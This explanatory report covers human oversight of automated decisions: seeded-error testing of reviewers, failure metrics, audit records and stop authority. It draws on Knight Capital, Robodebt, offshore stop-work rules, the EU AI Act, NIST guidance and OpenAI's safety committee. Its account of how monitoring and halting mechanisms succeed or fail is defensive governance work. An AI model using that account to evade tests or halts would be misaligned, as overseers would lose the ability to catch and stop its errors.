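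Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Reviewers at the benefits agency could recognise an invented payslip as a test if its typeface were unfamiliar. The agency can build more realistic test cases from errors the system has made, changing the names and amounts. Officials outside the review team can then try to pick the invented files out of a pile of real ones, and the agency can discard those they recognise.

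### When reviewers know they are being tested

Reviewers also learn to recognise repeated test cases. Ghanem recommends keeping the set secret and replacing it regularly. The TSA may remove a projected image that most screeners detect and reassess one that they often miss. This keeps the test challenging but changes its difficulty. If the agency dropped every case that its reviewers found easy, its measured catch rate would fall even if the reviewers were no worse. It should keep some cases of stable difficulty so that it can compare results over time.

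Who runs the test also matters. The TSA carries out about 6,500 covert tests a year in which people try to take prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff normally organise them. In 2015, the agency hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that local staff had struggled to keep the tests secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find people the screeners would not recognise. The gap later narrowed, which the TSA attributed to better communication with local managers.

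The benefits agency should therefore have people outside the review team write and insert its seeded errors. The ICO also suggests mystery shopping, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. A single failure under either method is not enough to judge a reviewer. GAO warned in an earlier report that covert test results alone could not comprehensively measure an individual screener's performance.

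Seeding errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a video surveillance simulation in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. Fifty seeded errors among 10,000 cases raise the share of wrong decisions only from 2% to about 2.5%, so the effect should be small. Seeding many more could make reviewers look more alert than they usually are.

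Finally, the agency has to remove every seeded case before it takes effect. It must block letters and payments to the invented applicants, and keep the cases out of the refusal statistics and any data used to retrain the model. At the end of each month, somebody should check that the number of cases removed equals the number planted.

### Whether reviewers miss the system's own errors more often

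Reviewers may catch invented errors and still miss the ones the system really makes. Ghanem's paper contains a way to measure this, the *coincident-failure ratio*:

ratio = share of all cases with an error that gets past review / (system's error rate × share of seeded errors missed).

A ratio of one means reviewers miss the system's errors as often as they miss independently seeded ones. A higher ratio means the system and its reviewers tend to fail on the same cases.

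If the agency's system gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers miss 38% of seeded errors, about 76 errors should get past them in 10,000 cases. If a blind recheck instead suggests that 120 did, about 1.6 times as many, then reviewers are catching only 40% of the system's real errors, even though they caught 62% of the seeded ones. One likely cause is that reviewers adopt the system's reasoning because its wrong conclusions, such as "Regular monthly income: $2,900", sound more plausible than errors someone typed into a test file.

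The ratio depends on three uncertain estimates, so a single month's result means little. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when people see the machine's answer before recording their own, but presents this as a hypothesis.

### Seven conditions for effective review

Ghanem also sets out seven conditions that a human review must meet and an indicator for each. Adapted to the benefits agency, they are:

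| Condition | Proposed indicator | Support cited for the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can decide cases unaided and keep practising | Catch rate on seeded errors without the system's help | A four-decade-old argument about skills lost to automation |
| They have enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available; queue length | None |
| They see the evidence, its origin and the system's uncertainty | Missing entries in the case records | None |
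| They judge before seeing the system's answer | Share of cases with a finding recorded first; rate of disagreement | Experiments on overreliance |
| They regularly encounter errors | Catch rate over time; override rate compared with the system's error rate | Research on complacency |
| They are independent of those who build or run the system | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest | A standard for checking software |
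| Somebody can halt the system in time | Time taken to halt it in exercises | None |

All seven indicators are proposals, though airports routinely measure one of them, the catch rate on seeded threats. Ghanem reports no new experiment and does not test whether organisations that do well on the indicators catch more errors. The evidence for judging first is mixed, since doing so did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment.

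The seeded catch rate measures how well reviewers perform, while reporting lines and complete records show only that good reviewing is possible. If the agency can track only a few indicators, it should start with the seeded catch rate, then compare overrides with errors and check review times.

### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a review

An auditor, a court or a new manager may later ask why the agency let the system continue. The individual case records explain what happened in each file, but the periodic review needs records of its own:

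- **The system as it was.** This includes the model version, instructions, benefit rules and confidence thresholds, with the date of each change.
- **The sample.** The agency keeps the list of cases it could have selected, the method of selection, the cases it drew and any it replaced.
- **The standards.** These are the definition of an error and the limits for action, with proof that the agency set them before seeing the results.
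- **The findings.** These include the reviewers' blind decisions, how the agency settled disagreements, and the totals with the number of cases behind each percentage.
- **The seeded cases.** For each one, the agency records the correct answer, who planted it, who reviewed it, what they decided and when someone removed it.
- **The decision.** The minutes name who attended, what they decided and why, and anyone who disagreed.
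- **The follow-up.** Each action has an owner, a deadline and evidence that somebody completed it.

Organisations easily neglect to follow up on what a review finds. The TSA analysed its covert tests nationally and made recommendations, but GAO found that the TSA did not ensure that airports carried them out.

The agency can test its records by giving one quarter's file to someone who took no part in the review. That person should be able to recalculate the catch rate, trace one seeded error from planting to removal and explain why the agency decided at the meeting to continue using the system. If outside contractors do the reviewing, the agency needs the same records from them, because the ICO expects the agency to check that contractors carry out reviews at the right stages and as instructed.

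## Why finding a fault is not enough without authority to stop the system

A periodic review can end in a decision to halt the system, but a serious fault can do most of its damage before the next meeting. Suppose the supplier updates the benefits agency's software one Monday, and from then on 30% of its decisions are wrong. A reviewer notices within hours that something is seriously wrong. She can override the refusals she reviews, but letters to everyone else keep going out until somebody stops the system.

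Crick argues that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available, as well as information and independence. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* goes further, arguing that someone must have the power to suspend a system, and that human participation can otherwise become little more than a compliance exercise.

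### Noticing, acting and acting in time

A checkpoint prevents harm from a fault only if someone notices the fault, someone acts on it, and the action comes in time. On average, the share of the harm it prevents is roughly

share prevented = n × a × t,

where n is the chance that someone notices the fault, a is the chance that someone then acts, and t is the share of the harm that the action still comes early enough to prevent.

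Because these values are multiplied, one very low value keeps the result low even when the others are high. Suppose n is 60% and t is 90%, but a is only 5% because reports of faults usually sit unread in a supervisor's inbox. The checkpoint then prevents 2.7% of the harm. Training that raises n to 90% would increase that share to about 4%. If supervisors instead acted on half of the reports, it would rise to 27%.

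The values also affect each other. Reviewers whose reports never lead to action may stop reporting faults, and eventually stop looking for them. The authority to stop the system can raise a and t directly, but it does not help anyone notice a fault.

### What five days of escalation cost

The illustrative agency's system makes about 333 decisions a day, weekends included, so the faulty update produces about 100 wrong decisions a day. The reviewer tells her supervisor on Monday. The supervisor asks the technical team on Tuesday, the team contacts the supplier on Wednesday, a lawyer reads the contract on Thursday, and a director agrees to a halt on Friday evening. Nobody has been especially slow, but about 500 wrong decisions have gone out, compared with about four if the reviewer could have halted the system within an hour.

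| Fault (illustrative) | Wrong decisions a day | Halt after an hour | Halt after five days | Halt after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update, 30% of decisions | 100 | 4 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Misread holiday pay, 0.3% of decisions | 1 | 0 or 1 | 5 | 30 |

A five-day delay matters much less for the holiday-pay fault. The agency could reasonably leave that decision to the usual chain of managers, provided they actually decide within days rather than months.

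The table counts wrong decisions only from the time someone notices the fault. If the agency reviews its sample a week after the decisions, the faulty update has already produced 700 wrong ones. The total is then 704 with an immediate halt and 1,200 if escalation takes five days. Reviewing each day's sample the next morning would prevent about 600 wrong decisions, slightly more than the authority to stop the system does, so the agency should do both.

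### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its share orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation. While handling 212 customer orders, the software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight Capital eventually lost over $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

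The fault occurred because a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still held an old trading function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so the function started running again on the eighth server. It no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

Staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old function. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

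When trading began, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

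Knight Capital had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that an employee asked to disconnect the router and a manager refused. The case is therefore better evidence that staff need a clear instruction to stop than that they lacked permission. They tried to diagnose the fault first, although a halt requires only knowing that the output is wrong. The SEC thought that a second technician's check of the installation, or proper monitoring of the emails, could also have prevented the loss. Knight Capital agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges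 without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Robodebt's four years

The fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted far longer. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, counting its early phases, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme went wrong in comparing tax records with reported income. Software spread a recipient's yearly pay evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average differed from the income she had reported for a fortnight, and she could not show that the average was wrong, the government demanded money back.

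Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000.

Officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Law Society Journal, the royal commission into Robodebt found no evidence that the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, received the advice at the time. An assistant director there also had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). A director shared her concern but felt under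 time pressure. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles to it.

Front-line Centrelink staff raised concerns once the debts appeared. Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions there until 2017, told the royal commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose (Bannister, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*). He said that each time staff raised concerns, they were told the system was working as intended (InDaily, 2023). In February 2017, another Centrelink worker, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, alleging that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers (The Northern Daily Leader).

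By then the department had already paused the system, in January 2017, to fix problems that recipients had experienced. It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. According to The New Daily (2024), Australia's Public Service Commissioner found that Campbell caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the resulting debts were potentially inaccurate. The anti-corruption investigation cleared her of corrupt conduct.

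A tribunal that heard appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the robodebt scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In legal terms, these rulings were overrides. The scheme also continued after Madeleine Masterton challenged her $40,000 debt in court. In March 2019, a government lawyer advised that she had a "very good" chance of winning, and the department dropped the debt that year. It did not wind back the scheme until November, eight months after the advice, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

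Front-line staff could not stop Robodebt because they lacked the authority, but that does not explain why the scheme lasted. The people who ran the department had the power to pause it and had done so before. Some bad news probably never reached them. *Lawyers scared of department boss, Robodebt royal commission told* (Johnson, 2023) reports that the commission heard lawyers had held on to adverse legal advice for months because they were too scared to pass it up to Campbell, the head of the department. But other warnings did reach the department's leaders, and the scheme resumed anyway.

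A summary of the royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, and public servants eager to deliver the savings ministers wanted. Even if Baker had been able to halt the scheme, his superiors could have restarted it the next day.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials. Either might have led officials to halt the scheme after some of its decisions were overridden. The commission also asked the government to consider a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to suspend them. This omission seems a weakness, because several outside bodies had already examined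 Robodebt without stopping it.

### When overriding is enough

A reviewer who can only override decisions still protects the applicants whose files she reads. If the agency holds every decision for approval and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 60 of the 100 wrong decisions the faulty update causes each day. Once one reviewer identifies the fault and tells the others what to look for, they may correct nearly all of them, in which case overriding achieves almost as much as stopping the system.

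This works only if a person sees each case before the letter goes out. A sample of 500 a month covers about 17 cases a day. Around five of those would be wrong, and reviewers would correct three, leaving 97 wrong decisions a day in place. The fewer cases the agency reviews in advance, the more it depends on someone being able to halt the system.

### When informal authority is enough

Knight Capital eventually stopped its router without a written procedure. At the benefits agency, a 45-minute delay would lead to about three wrong decisions, so a reviewer there who can phone a manager with access to the controls may not need written authority to stop the system.

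Robodebt may also have ended because an official acted without waiting for permission. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell as head of the department, told the royal commission that she herself had to end averaging because the government was slow to decide. The minister, Stuart Robert, blamed the department for the delay, according to InQueensland's *Ex-minister tells inquiry he defended robodebt policy even when he had doubts* (2023).

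Informal arrangements fail when the right person is on leave or does not want to be involved. Suppose the phone call leads to a halt within an hour four times out of five, and otherwise the report takes five days to go through the usual channels. The faulty update would then cause about 103 wrong decisions on average, 100 of them from the times when the call fails. A manager who remembers the four quick halts could easily conclude that the arrangement works.

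### When people have authority but do not use it

Written authority to stop a system does not help if using it damages the reviewer's career. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, who expects nobody to press the red button if there is a penalty for it. Leon's experience gives this opinion some support. She believed that her frank advice to ministers contributed to losing her job in 2019, according to InDaily's *Minister vowed to ‘double down’ on illegal robodebt* (2023). Others may judge her record differently, since the Public Service Commissioner later found that she had breached the code of conduct 13 times.

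For the agency as a whole, halting the system on a suspicion is often worthwhile. Deciding a day's 333 claims by hand, at 20 minutes each, costs about $5,300. If the delay costs each applicant $5, the total rises to about $7,000. If the update really is faulty and each wrong decision does $1,300 of lasting damage, halting for a day prevents $130,000 of harm. The agency should therefore halt the system if the chance of a real fault is more than about 5%.

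The reviewer has reasons to wait until she is nearly certain. If she halts the system by mistake, her director will know she caused the delay, but if she does nothing and the fault is real, the wrong refusals may go unnoticed for months and may never be connected with her. An agency that wants people to stop the system when there is a 5% chance of a fault has to accept that most halts near that threshold will be unnecessary, and must not punish the people who order them.

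### When too many people can stop the system

If each of 14 reviewers halted the system by mistake for one day a year, the halts would cost the agency about $98,000. A five-day delay in stopping the faulty update would cause $650,000 of damage. Even with that many mistaken halts, giving reviewers the authority to stop the system would be worthwhile if it prevented one such delay a year.

But the figures hold only if officials can take over the work. Deciding 333 claims by hand takes 111 hours, or 18 people working six hours each. An agency that had cut its team to two reviewers could decide only 36 claims a day, so the backlog would grow by nearly 300 a day. Stopping the system without a safe fallback can do as much harm as a moderate fault.

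The kind of action reviewers can halt matters more than the number of reviewers who can halt it. Mistakenly halting new refusals makes some applicants wait longer, but mistakenly halting payments already in progress may cause thousands of families to miss their rent. The agency could let every reviewer halt refusals but allow only a few senior people to halt payments.

A reviewer's authority to stop a system should not include permission to experiment with a fix. Knight Capital's staff made matters worse by changing the software in a hurry.

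### How quickly someone must be able to stop the system

A checkpoint without stop authority is not worthless, and stop authority alone does not make a checkpoint work. How much an organisation needs it depends on how fast a fault does harm compared with how fast the usual chain of managers can respond. The agency can calculate the longest acceptable delay:

longest delay = further wrong decisions it can accept / wrong decisions per day.

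If the agency can accept ten more wrong decisions after someone notices a fault, it has ten days to deal with misread holiday pay but only 2.4 hours for the faulty update. Knight Capital's router made almost 90,000 unwanted trades a minute, too many for any person to stop in time, so the router needed an automatic cut-off.

If the usual chain reliably acts within the time limit, the agency doesn't need a separate stop authority. If it is slower, better reviewers cannot make up for the delay, and someone on duty must be able to halt that part of the system without asking first. The agency also needs a rule about who may restart the system and on what evidence, because Robodebt resumed in 2017 with its central fault intact.

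## Writing down who may stop the system, and how

Before a system goes wrong, staff should know who may stop it, on what grounds, and who may restart it. Offshore oil drilling has some of the most detailed rules on these questions.

### Stop work authority on offshore rigs

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in April 2010. The US government then made offshore operators adopt formal safety programmes, and a further rule in the Federal Register (2013) added two powers. *Stop work authority* lets any worker stop a dangerous job, and *ultimate work authority* lets one designated person make the final decisions on a rig or platform. The current wording is in sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*.

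Everyone on the facility, including contractors' employees, may stop work or refuse a task if there is an "imminent risk or danger", meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Whoever receives the order to stop must obey it immediately. The person in charge of the job then makes sure the work stops safely and in an orderly way, so a new worker who notices a gas leak does not need to know how to shut down a well.

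Work resumes only when the person with ultimate work authority decides that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must know who holds the authority at any moment, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, one person must hold it for the whole operation.

Operators must teach new workers the procedure and review it at every safety meeting. They also include it in the hazard analysis that workers sign before a job. The section on stopping work does not require a record of each stop, and its only mention of reprisals is the phrase "without fear of reprisal".

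### Why workers hold back

It is hard to say how often workers use this authority. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) notes that there are few US studies of such programmes. When the government consulted on the offshore rule, one commenter proposed an anonymous survey at least every three years to check whether practices such as stopping work had become established. The regulator saw value in the idea, but the current rules do not require a survey.

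The union's guide also summarises accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency. Both companies running the Deepwater Horizon operation, BP and Transocean, already allowed any employee to stop work. The board found that workers with this authority are less likely to stop work if they do not clearly understand the risks.

Four workers died at a California refinery in 1999 while replacing pipes on a unit that was still running. Managers said afterwards that the workers should have stopped the job. The board replied that stopping a job is hardest once it has begun, because a worker may have to contradict a supervisor while contractors and equipment stand idle at the company's expense.

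In 2007, five people died in a fire inside a tunnel at a hydroelectric plant in Colorado. The contract gave authority to stop the work to the power company's employees but not to the contractor's crew, who were doing the work.

These cases show that the authority to stop work can fail even when workers formally have it. They come from investigations of serious accidents, so they cannot show how many accidents the authority has prevented. According to the union, the reasons workers hold back include fear of retaliation, pressure to keep production going, a belief that the decision belongs to management, and the lack of written criteria. Some also expect nothing to change because managers ignored earlier reports. A benefits official with 36 files a day to get through could hold back for all of these reasons.

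The board criticized the offshore rule itself for giving workers the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop work, because a company can then blame them for not stopping. British and Norwegian law avoids this by placing no such duty on safety representatives, and Norway also frees them from liability for losses caused by a stop. The board also considered "imminent" danger too narrow a ground for stopping work, and said that losing a critical safeguard should be enough, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

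California's 2017 rule for oil refineries divides the authority to stop work into levels. Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury, or recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. That operator can then shut the unit down without asking management. The employer must record each recommendation and shutdown, which the offshore rule does not require.

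### What the AI rules settle

According to the European Commission's text of Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, the supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output, or to decide not to use it at all in a particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14(4) does not specify who in the organisation may press the button.

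Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. Its second paragraph requires oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify whether "authority" includes ordering a halt. The third paragraph leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff. This is the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which predates the Digital Omnibus's amendment of the Act in July 2026.

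Under the fifth paragraph, the organisation must suspend the system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk, as the Act defines the term. It must also inform the supplier or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. If the benefits agency left a reviewer's report in an inbox for five days, it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to act until the director read the report. An internal rule that lets the reviewer halt the system therefore helps the agency comply.

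AESIA's guide adds that every high-risk system needs a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however much autonomy it has, and that a business continuity plan should allow the service to recover. The guide also states that the supplier's manuals should explain how to interrupt the system. The agency has to decide who will be on duty to do so.

In item 2.4 of *Manage*, part of its guidance on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to assign responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system that does not perform as intended. Reasons to bypass or deactivate a system include risks above the organisation's tolerance and an approaching danger that the organisation cannot reduce in time. NIST also suggests setting thresholds in advance, planning backup systems, preserving evidence, finding the root cause and agreeing on criteria for putting the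 system back into use. NIST describes its suggestions as voluntary and is updating the framework behind them.

| Rule | What it settles | What it wants in writing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling rules | Everyone may stop work, and one person decides when to resume | The procedure, training records and each decision to resume | What counts as reprisal |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | The system must allow people to override and halt it | Nothing specific in these two points | Who may halt it, when, and who restarts it |
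| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | No specific document | Whether their authority includes a halt |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation must suspend a system that may present a risk | No internal document, but it must inform the supplier or distributor and the authority | Who decides, and when use may resume |
| NIST MANAGE 2.4 (voluntary) | Organisations should assign responsibility and set thresholds | A record and review of each incident that leads to deactivation | Who may halt the system, and how to protect them |

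None of these AI provisions protects the person who orders a halt. An organisation has to add that protection itself.

### Who may halt the system, and at what hours

The document should assign the authority to stop the system to roles, because a list of names goes out of date as soon as someone resigns. A daily duty list should name the person in each senior role and a deputy, because job titles alone let everyone assume that someone else is on duty. The Californian levels suit the benefits agency, which could let every reviewer halt refusals but only the duty manager and the deputy halt payments.

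The hours matter because the system keeps making decisions over the weekend. If the faulty update from the previous section, which makes 30% of decisions wrong, arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody can stop the system until 9 a.m. on Monday, it will make about 260 wrong decisions. The agency could pay someone to be on call. It would be cheaper to let the system run all weekend but hold its refusals and suspensions until someone with the authority to stop it is back at work.

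### What counts as sufficient grounds

If the document's only instruction is to "stop when something seems seriously wrong", reviewers will wait until they are certain. The document should list some events that always justify stopping the system, defined by facts a reviewer can see for herself.

The agency can calculate one such trigger, a reviewer objecting to five or more of her 36 daily files. When the system is working normally, a reviewer objects, rightly or wrongly, to about 2.2% of randomly assigned files, so she will reach five by chance about once in 950 working days. A team of 14 will therefore raise a false alarm every three or four months, each costing about $7,000 for a day's halt. During the faulty update, each reviewer has an 83% chance of reaching five on the first day, so at least one of the 14 almost certainly will.

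The threshold has to fit the queue's error rate. Among the 1,000 doubtful cases, where 12% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer would find five wrong decisions by chance on about one day in six. A threshold of eight would suit that queue better.

A count like this will not detect misread holiday pay, which affects only one case a day. For such faults, a repeated cause should trigger a stop, such as two errors of the same kind in one day. Following the Chemical Safety Board's criticism, the loss of a safeguard should also trigger one. If a single refusal goes out without the approval it needed, the hold has failed, even if the refusal was correct.

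To avoid the blame problem, the document can give reviewers the right to halt the system and require the duty manager to halt it when a listed event occurs. Reviewers should also be free to act on an honest suspicion that fits nothing on the list.

### What stops and what carries on

A halt should cover the smallest part of the system that certainly contains the fault. If nobody is sure which part that is, a larger part should stop. The switch should be in the agency's own software for letters and payments, so that it works even if the supplier or the AI system does not respond.

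It also has to hold back decisions that the system has made but the agency has not yet sent. If the letters go out at night and a reviewer halts the system at 3 p.m., about 208 decisions from that day are already waiting. During the faulty update, about 62 of them would be wrong.

The safe state depends on how much work people can take over. If the whole system stops, the agency's 14 reviewers have 84 hours a day between them, enough to decide 252 of the 333 daily claims by hand, so the backlog grows by about 80 claims a day. If the agency halts only refusals, and the system can still be trusted to grant claims, the reviewers have about 100 cases a day to decide, which takes 33 hours. Even if the faulty update doubled the number of proposed refusals, the reviewers could still decide them all.

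The document should say who must be told about a halt, because people who don't know about it may work against it. A technician who sees that the system has stopped may restart it, trying to help. Appeals staff also need to know, since some of their callers will have received an incorrect letter.

### Protecting the person who stops it

A promise of "no reprisals" is hard to enforce. The United Steelworkers' guide includes a more specific agreement from a refinery in Delaware City. Under it, workers who use their authority to stop work lose no pay, seniority or benefits, even if the danger turns out not to have existed. The highest-ranking executive and the local union president sign a card that states this right, and everyone carries a copy.

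For reviewers, the more likely penalty for stopping the system is a poor performance rating, because their output falls while it is stopped. The document should exclude those hours from their targets. The guide also recommends praising people who use their authority to stop the system, if they agree to be praised, and banning blame for those who did not use it.

### Who may restart it

Offshore, one person decides when work resumes. Some of the union's agreements, including one at Chevron Phillips, instead require a consensus with the affected workers. Consensus makes it harder for a manager to restart a faulty system, which happened with Robodebt, but it also lets one stubborn person keep applicants waiting. A reasonable compromise is to leave the decision to a second person who did not order the halt and is not responsible for clearing the queue. The person who ordered the halt can object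 in writing, and a more senior official then settles the disagreement.

The evidence needed to restart the system should depend on the fault. If 30% of decisions were wrong, reviewers could check 16 new decisions at random. If the fault were still there, they would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one error, even if they noticed only 60% of the errors in the files they checked. For misread holiday pay, they would need to check more than 1,600 random files to have the same chance, so the agency should instead test applications whose payslips include holiday pay.

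### An example for the benefits agency

A complete document can fit on a page. All details here are illustrative.

**Authority to stop the claims system**

1. **Who.** Every reviewer may halt refusals. The duty manager, or the deputy on the day's duty list, may halt any part of the system, including payments. Nobody needs permission first.
2. **Hours.** The duty manager or deputy is available from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days. The system sends no refusals or suspensions at other times.
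3. **Grounds.** An honest suspicion of a fault that could recur is enough. The duty manager must halt the affected part after five apparent errors in one reviewer's ordinary files in a day (eight in the doubtful queue), two errors with the same cause in a day, a decision sent without a required approval, or a wrong result in the daily test applications.
4. **How.** Reviewers press "Stop refusals" on the review screen or call the duty desk. If it is unclear which part is faulty, the duty manager stops the larger part. A halt also holds all unsent letters.
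5. **Applicants.** Officials decide waiting claims by hand, starting with people who could lose their homes. Existing payments continue, and no suspension takes effect. Applicants miss no deadline because of the halt. After five working days, the agency tells everyone still waiting about the delay and offers a provisional payment to those whose rent is due. It reclaims this money only if the applicant gave false information. Officials also recheck refusals sent since the fault began and correct the wrong ones without waiting for an appeal.
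6. **Notification.** The person who orders the halt tells the duty manager at once. Within an hour, the duty manager tells the director, the technical team, the appeals team and the supplier. The agency's lawyer informs the regulator if the law requires it.
7. **Protection.** Nobody loses pay, promotion or a good performance rating for an honest halt, even if there was no fault. Hours during a halt do not count towards targets. The agency does not discipline reviewers for failing to order one.
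8. **Restart.** The head of quality decides after seeing the cause, the correction and the test results, and writes down her reasons first. If the person who ordered the halt objects, the director decides.
9. **Record.** The duty manager records who ordered the halt, when and why, which parts stopped, when the last letter left and how many people it affected.
10. **Practice.** New staff order a practice halt in their first week. The agency holds a timed drill every quarter and checks everyone's access every month.

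The director signs the document, and each reviewer gets a copy.

### Testing the halt

In a timed drill, an observer gives a reviewer a realistic sign of a fault and starts a clock. The clock stops when the last output goes out, which may be long after the system makes its last decision. Suppose the reviewer orders a halt at 10:00 and the system stops deciding at 10:12, but an outside printing company posts letters from an earlier file until 13:20. If the letters leave at an even rate, about 14 wrong ones would go out after the order during a real faulty update. An agency that can accept only ten wrong letters has failed the drill.

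The agency should run some drills on the live system, because a test copy may not be connected to the printer and a half-hour halt delays only about seven claims. Some drills should be unannounced and rely on the deputy to carry out the halt. The eCFR rules require offshore operators to analyse and critique each emergency drill to correct weaknesses, and the agency would benefit from doing the same.

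Four successful drills a year are weak evidence that the halt works, because if it failed one time in five, the agency would still have a 41% chance of passing all four. The agency should therefore check the separate parts of the process more often. Once a month, everyone on the duty list can log in and open the halt screen without pressing the button. This finds expired passwords, people who have left and deputies who never received access.

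Finding the processes that keep running after a stop takes longer. Staff first list everything the system can trigger, such as letters, text messages, payments, alerts to other agencies, scheduled overnight jobs and repeated attempts after an error. They should include any backup server that starts automatically when the main one stops, because a deliberate halt would start it too. Knight Capital lost control of its orders because of one server that a technician had overlooked.

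The agency can then submit marked applications from invented people just before and during a drill. Over the next day, staff search for those names in every connected system. A letter or payment record created after the halt means the switch failed to stop some process. The agency has to block and remove these cases, as it does with seeded errors.

### A stop authority over a whole company's releases

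OpenAI has given a similar power to a board committee. Its Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, can delay a major model release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). The Decoder reported an earlier version of this power, which the committee shared with the full board.

The power gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. The company signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release.

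Those grounds are broad and do not require an imminent danger. The committee also remains part of the nonprofit. On safety and security questions, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this restriction the most important of 20 concessions the two states obtained.

The strongest measure named is halting a release, so it is unclear how far the power extends to a model already in use. The Decoder reported that senior management briefs the committee on its evaluations of major releases, so the committee partly depends on information from the people whose plans it may stop. The chair, Zico Kolter, described the power more modestly than Delaware did, telling Fortune (2025) that the committee can "request delays" until the company meets certain conditions. The other three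 members also sit on OpenAI's board, though chief executive Sam Altman left the committee in 2024.

Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted or required changes to a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell from his answer whether the committee has used its power or whether the company would obey. The benefits agency can avoid that doubt by publishing how often its staff halted the system, for how long and why.

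## Approving the actions of AI agents

The benefits agency's system proposes one decision per application, which a reviewer can hold, read and release. An AI agent instead carries out a longer task by taking many actions itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as working in a cycle of planning a step, acting and observing the result. The software around the agent can pause this cycle until a person gives permission.

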